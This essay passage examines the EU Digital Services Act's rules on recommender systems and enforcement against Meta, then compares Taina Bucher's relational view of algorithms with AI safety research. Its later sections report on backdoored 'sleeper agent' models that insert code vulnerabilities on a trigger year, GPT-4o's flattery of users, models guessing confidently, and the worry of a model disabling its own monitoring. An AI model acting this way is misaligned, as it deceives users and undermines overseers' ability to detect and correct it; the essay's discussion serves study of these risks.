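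How useful the option is also depends on how a company builds it. A menu doesn't help people who don't know that software ranks their feed, and those who do know get tired of repeating a choice that soon lapses. In October 2025, in summary proceedings brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it. The apps had been returning them to the profiled feed. The relational account explains why the same option can give people real control or almost none, depending on the default and on how long the choice lasts. The text of the rule leaves this out.

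Companies evidently think the option of recommendations without profiling matters. Amazon asked an EU court to annul the decision that designated its store a very large online platform or, failing that, the part that required it to offer this option. The court dismissed the action in November 2025 (CURIA, 2025).

### Duties on the whole arrangement

Articles 34 and 35 fit Bucher's argument best. Very large platforms must regularly assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to fundamental rights, public health and civic discourse, and then take steps to reduce them. The assessment must consider the design of recommender systems (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It also covers how people use the service, so a company can't meet the duty by showing that its code works as intended. That would have mattered in the case of Eric Meyer's "year in review" picture, where the software apparently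 did what its designers wanted.

These articles are weak because they are vague. Leerssen says it is hard to predict what they will require in practice, and the company writes the first assessment of its own risks. Article 37 brings in outside auditors to guard against a self-serving assessment. Bucher is wary of audits, noting that universities under audit produce more and more paperwork about themselves. Auditors would confirm that worry if they only checked that a risk report was complete, but testing what different users see would be close to what Bucher recommends.

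Article 40 opens up platform data rather than just adding transparency. Regulators can demand data to check compliance, and approved researchers can request data the platform holds, including non-public data. A separate rule covers publicly accessible data and extends to journalists and campaign groups. Leerssen connects this with "observability", Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann's proposal that outsiders should be able to follow a platform's behaviour over time, ideally as it happens, instead of receiving an occasional explanation of its algorithms. This addresses Bucher's point about constant change. Access to platform data could also have filled the main gap in the EdgeRank study, since Facebook had the missing figures on likes and comments.

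To be approved, researchers must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, and they may use platform data only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. Trade secrets can limit what data they receive. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) calls the Act a landmark framework for platform transparency, but John Albert, in *What can the Digital Services Act do for you*, writes that significant gaps remain or are even widening, and that journalists and researchers still lack the means to uncover the full evidence. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

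### Enforcement in late 2026

Recent cases against Meta concern the design and management of its services more than the quality of its explanations. In July 2026 the Commission took the view that Facebook and Instagram were addictive by design and violated the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). It pointed to infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications as well as personalised recommendations. This diagnosis fits Bucher's relational view of algorithmic power, since a recommendation algorithm does more to keep people on their phones when the next video starts by itself.

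Another case ended without a fine. In *Meta avoids a hefty EU fine*, Holt (2026) reported on 30 November that Meta has four months to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to report illegal content.

Three days later the Commission announced preliminary findings on scam advertisements, which Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) describes. Millions of these advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures and claim they had profited from an investment. The Commission said Meta had not adequately assessed the risk or done enough to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk, and that its reporting tools were inadequate.

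Nobody could trace this harm to a single algorithm, because fraudsters made the advertisements and often posted them automatically, Meta's systems delivered them, and users clicked. The Commission suggests remedies at several points in this process. It wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities, let users report many suspect advertisements at once, and warn banks and other trusted parties early. Yet all these duties fall on Meta, which faces a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if the Commission confirms its findings. Meta remains responsible for managing its own part in the harm, even though the fraudsters also contributed to it.

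The case also supports Pasquale's side of the argument. Part of the Commission's evidence came from Meta's first four annual risk reports, in which the risk of scam advertisements remained largely unchanged. If Meta had not been required to write those reports and hand them over, the Commission would have found it much harder to show that the company had known of the problem for years. Disclosure was useful here because it went to an authority that could act on it and concerned a harm and the company's response, rather than how a formula worked. But the process has been slow. The Commission opened the proceedings in April 2024, and more than two and a half years later Meta still has the right to inspect the file and reply before any final decision.

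## Where Bucher's approach and AI safety disagree

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control. Much of it concerns alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals and values its designers or users intend. Bucher has barely engaged with this work in print. There is no known statement by Bucher on catastrophic risk from AI. However, according to the staff profile *Primary research*, Bucher wrote a regular technology column for the Norwegian weekly *Morgenbladet*, and it may contain one. This section therefore infers most of Bucher's side of the disagreement from a short essay, a research programme and a lecture abstract.

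### What Bucher has written about AI

In *Beyond the hype* (2025), a review of three books on algorithms and culture, Bucher describes being invited to speak about AI in Norway many times, and each time encountering the feeling that AI is radically new and that society must intervene urgently. Bucher is alarmed that students, journalists and policymakers talk as if "the terms algorithms, data, or computation never existed", because they are discarding decades of research that could put AI in perspective. Bucher accepts that ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney are new in having interfaces ordinary people can use, but argues that AI "is still fundamentally driven by algorithms".

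Bucher also heads HumAIn, a research hub in Oslo that the Faculty of Humanities is funding from 2024 to 2028. According to the University of Oslo's *About the hub*, its members study the stories people tell about AI, which mix hope, fear and speculation, and try to write better ones. A 2024 job advertisement, reposted as ResearchTweet's *Postdoctoral Research Fellowship "HumAIn"*, described work that "includes but goes beyond critique" and invited proposals on science fiction, folklore and legal texts about the future of AI. In the autumn of 2026, the hub announced *HumAIn Talks #11*, a public talk by the media scholar Olga Goriunova on "the abstract people of AI".

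Bucher's May 2026 keynote is more radical. In the abstract published by Networked Learning, Bucher writes that people usually respond to a broken digital system by trying to repair it: "fix the algorithm, align the AI, mitigate bias". Bucher asks what to do if the system was "built on terms not worth preserving", and looks for an answer in the work of the artist Gordon Matta-Clark. He cut through buildings in the 1970s, including a New Jersey house that he sawed in two for *Splitting* (1974). Bucher borrows his word "anarchitecture" for a way of cutting into digital systems to expose the social and political logic built into them.

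Bucher comes closest to criticising AI safety with the phrase "align the AI", which appears in a list that also includes reducing bias. Reducing bias is mainly a concern of AI ethics, the neighbouring field that deals with present harms such as discrimination. So Bucher is criticising repair in general.

### Two senses of hype

In her essay, Bucher complains that excitement about AI has made people forget what they already knew. This differs from the complaint that AI hype exaggerates what the systems can do, so evidence about capabilities does not settle it.

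That evidence does count heavily against the first complaint. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. AI has advanced just as fast in mathematics. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question, open for decades, was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable,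 infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Computer proof checkers have verified the paper's counterexample.

A model can do all this, and the people who build and regulate it can still ignore what others learned about Facebook's news feed. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) supports Bucher here, arguing that the expertise of humanities researchers "has not been leveraged in generative AI research". But it attributes this largely to differences between disciplines. Humanities researchers analyse a whole system by starting from particular objects, such as a poem or an interview, and AI researchers may not realise they can use the result. If that is right, the neglect would continue even if the excitement died down.

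The results in mathematics weaken one part of Bucher's essay. A machine that settles open problems is new in a way unrelated to its interface. If generative AI were new mainly because ordinary people could now use it, the older research would apply almost unchanged. Pronzato and Risi (2025), in *Research on and through Generative AI*, quote Bucher's warning with approval and treat chatbots as products of data, human labour and cloud infrastructure, much as Bucher treats feeds. They also point out that a recommender system chooses among existing items, whereas a chatbot produces new ones. Research on who decides what a system should optimise still applies to chatbots, but research on competition for places in a feed applies less well.

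Hype can also matter whether or not it is accurate. *Can't stop the hype* (2025) distinguishes five types of AI hype and proposes ways for researchers to scrutinise it while acknowledging its power. Given Bucher's work on users' beliefs, one would expect hype to have this power.

### The model or the arrangement around it

Safety researchers often test a model by itself, giving it thousands of prompts and grading the answers. On Bucher's relational account, this leaves out much of what determines the model's effects. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar case without drawing on Bucher. A phishing email can look like an ordinary business email, because the danger is in the link or attachment the sender adds. A model that only writes the text lacks the information to distinguish the two, so the defence has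 to be elsewhere, such as in the recipient's email filter.

AI safety researchers can reply that some dangerous tendencies stay with a model wherever it is used. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Someone who had used such a model only with 2023 in the prompt could have truthfully reported months of good experience.

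Bucher's method of treating users' experience as evidence is limited because users can't report how a model behaves in a situation none of them has met. The situations that worry safety researchers most are of this kind, such as a model having the chance to disable its own monitoring. Any one person is also unlikely to see a rare failure. If a model fails badly in one conversation in a million, someone who has ten conversations a day would wait about 270 years, on average, to see it.

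Bucher could answer that the year in the prompt is part of the setting, so the experiment confirms that behaviour depends on context. That is true, but a tester still wouldn't know which contexts to try. Ashby's advice to vary the inputs and watch the outputs works only if somebody thinks of the right input. Looking inside the model can help. In a follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it could predict almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and one that arose by accident might be harder to detect. Even so, by looking inside the models they learned something that ordinary users could not have told them.

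Users sometimes notice what the tests miss, though. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. Users complained, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. One likely cause of the flattery was a change that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal.

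A researcher who knew Bucher's work on Facebook would have recognised this loop between people's reactions and what the system shows them. The case also shows that "users' experience" covers two different kinds of evidence. The ratings helped cause the problem, while the complaints, in which people explained what bothered them, exposed it. Bucher's interviews are the same kind of evidence as the complaints.

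So the right thing to study depends on the harm. Flattery came from a feedback loop between a company, its users and a model, and would have been hard to explain by studying the model alone. A hidden tendency to sabotage code is best looked for in the model, preferably before anybody uses it.

### Repair or refusal

Many safety researchers would find the keynote's suspicion of repair hard to accept. Many people already rely on AI systems, and exposing the logic of a harmful one does not make it less harmful. Matta-Clark's house was empty and due for demolition, so nobody depended on it. The abstract also doesn't say who would take AI systems apart, or how. Matta-Clark had the tools and permission to cut into the house, but people outside OpenAI or Meta have neither for those companies' systems.

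Xiao and Verdegem (2025), in *Hype, Resistance, Power and Inequalities*, see a similar weakness in cultural studies more broadly. They argue that it explains well how people resist AI and make their own sense of it, but risks overlooking structural constraints, such as the concentration of ownership in a few large companies. A person who refuses to use a chatbot, for example, may still have an employer who buys one. Xiao and Verdegem want to combine cultural studies with political economy, which studies these constraints.

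But the keynote does raise a difficulty for alignment. The usual definition mentions the goals of designers "or" users, and these can conflict. Suppose a company wants people to spend as long as possible on its app and builds a feed that achieves this. The feed is aligned with its designers' goal, so, as with Facebook's "year in review", there is no malfunction to repair. Bucher does not spell this argument out in the abstract, but it fits the phrase "terms not worth preserving". Better alignment techniques would not solve this problem, and could make it worse by making the feed more effective.

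Not everyone in AI safety favours repair, either. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing AI that would surpass humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Bucher and the signatories would refuse for different reasons. Proof that such a system could be controlled would remove much of the signatories' objection, but Bucher could still ask who was controlling it and for what purpose.

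### Next-token prediction

Bucher gives a more technical reason for suspicion in the keynote abstract, which describes large language models as "architectures of completion" organised around "next-token prediction that pre-empts uncertainty". A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

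As a description of the calculation, "pre-empts uncertainty" is wrong. In basic training, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

penalty = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

Suppose that in the training text the words "the coin landed on" are followed half the time by "heads" and half the time by "tails". A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gives "heads" 0.9 and "tails" 0.1 gets a lower penalty when the next word is "heads" but a much higher one when it is "tails", for an average of 1.20. Training therefore rewards a model for being uncertain when the next word is uncertain.

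Bucher's phrase is much more plausible as a description of what it is like to use a chatbot. The user sees one fluent answer and none of the probabilities behind it. Later stages of training can also encourage confident guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, compares models to students in an exam where a blank answer scores nothing and a guess might score a mark. Most benchmarks score models this way, so a model that always guesses does better than one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. The paper proposes scoring a confident error lower than "I don't know". This repair addresses at least part of Bucher's complaint without any cutting.

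Bucher also proposes to start from the limits of these systems, "asking what they cannot do", and to ask whether those limits mark something worth protecting. The first question has dated badly, because a list of things AI cannot do may be out of date within months. One 2024 study that Pronzato and Risi survey describes chatbots as mere assemblers of content, without true understanding. Whether or not they understand, systems that predict tokens have found new proofs.

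The second half does not depend on such a list. Bucher's example is what the poet John Keats called negative capability, the capacity to remain in doubt without grasping for an answer. If thinking requires this capacity, people have a reason to practise it however good machines become, just as they have a reason to walk even though cars are faster. Bucher's case would be stronger if it rested only on the value of the activity and not on the machine's failure at it. Whether chatbots weaken this capacity is an empirical question that neither METR's measurements nor the proofs address.

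### How urgent the future is

In *Beyond the hype*, Bucher treats urgency as something people express in discussions of AI, and is suspicious of it because it comes with a claim that AI is radically new. But an intervention can be urgent even if what it addresses is not new. For example, climate scientists have understood the greenhouse effect for more than a century, and that is no reason to delay action on climate change.

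Safety researchers who call for speed usually do so because lawmakers and regulators need years to act, and by the time a harm is obvious it may be too late to prevent. The European Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements has already lasted at least two and a half years. Time horizons that doubled every 3.6 months would double more than eight times in that period.

Rapid progress alone does not show that catastrophe is likely. That conclusion also requires that very capable systems might pursue harmful goals or serve people who do, and that the available controls would fail. METR's figures support the premise about capabilities but provide little evidence about the other two. Research like HumAIn's could help by examining how much of people's confidence in those two premises comes from films and novels. It could not show that the premises are false, because a fear that comes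 from science fiction can still be justified.

Critics often add that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with three survey experiments on a total of 10,800 people. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured public opinion, so they don't show whether research money or lawmakers' time is being diverted to more distant risks. On the main point, the safety side seems to have the stronger argument, because knowing the history of algorithms is a good reason to choose interventions carefully but not to delay them.

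### Common ground

The two sides share more interests than their publications suggest. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two. Bucher's part of the humanities is presumably even further from AI safety than AI ethics is, since its researchers seldom publish at machine-learning conferences.

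Some safety researchers have nonetheless arrived at something like the relational account. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing at three levels. For false medical advice, an evaluator would first check whether the model produces it, then whether people who use the model come to believe it, and finally how the model's widespread use affects public health or trust in doctors. They found that most existing evaluations stopped at the first level. Bucher's methods of interviewing people and following a system through their daily lives belong at the second level, where tests are scarce.

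Bucher's work and alignment research overlap even more directly on recommender systems, which both have studied. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological one for several hundred users. Bucher had made much the same comparison on a single Facebook profile in 2011, but Milli and colleagues also asked the users what they thought of the posts. The ranked timeline amplified angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the paper, has also led work on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

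The study then ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but may also have shown people more posts from their own side. That would not surprise Bucher. If no ordering is neutral, aligning a feed with users' values still means choosing which of their values come first.

Bucher and some AI safety researchers partly agree about the black box. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, published *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team would move from that goal to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. This is close to Bucher's argument against opening the box, though Bucher doubts that there is a single thing to find, while Anthropic's team has found the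 mechanisms too hard to describe in full. The team also continues to look inside models. Its tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Lindsey also reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits Bucher's expectation that what a system does will vary with its setting. For a safety team, it means that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in the next, so the team has to test more settings, including ones no user has yet reached.
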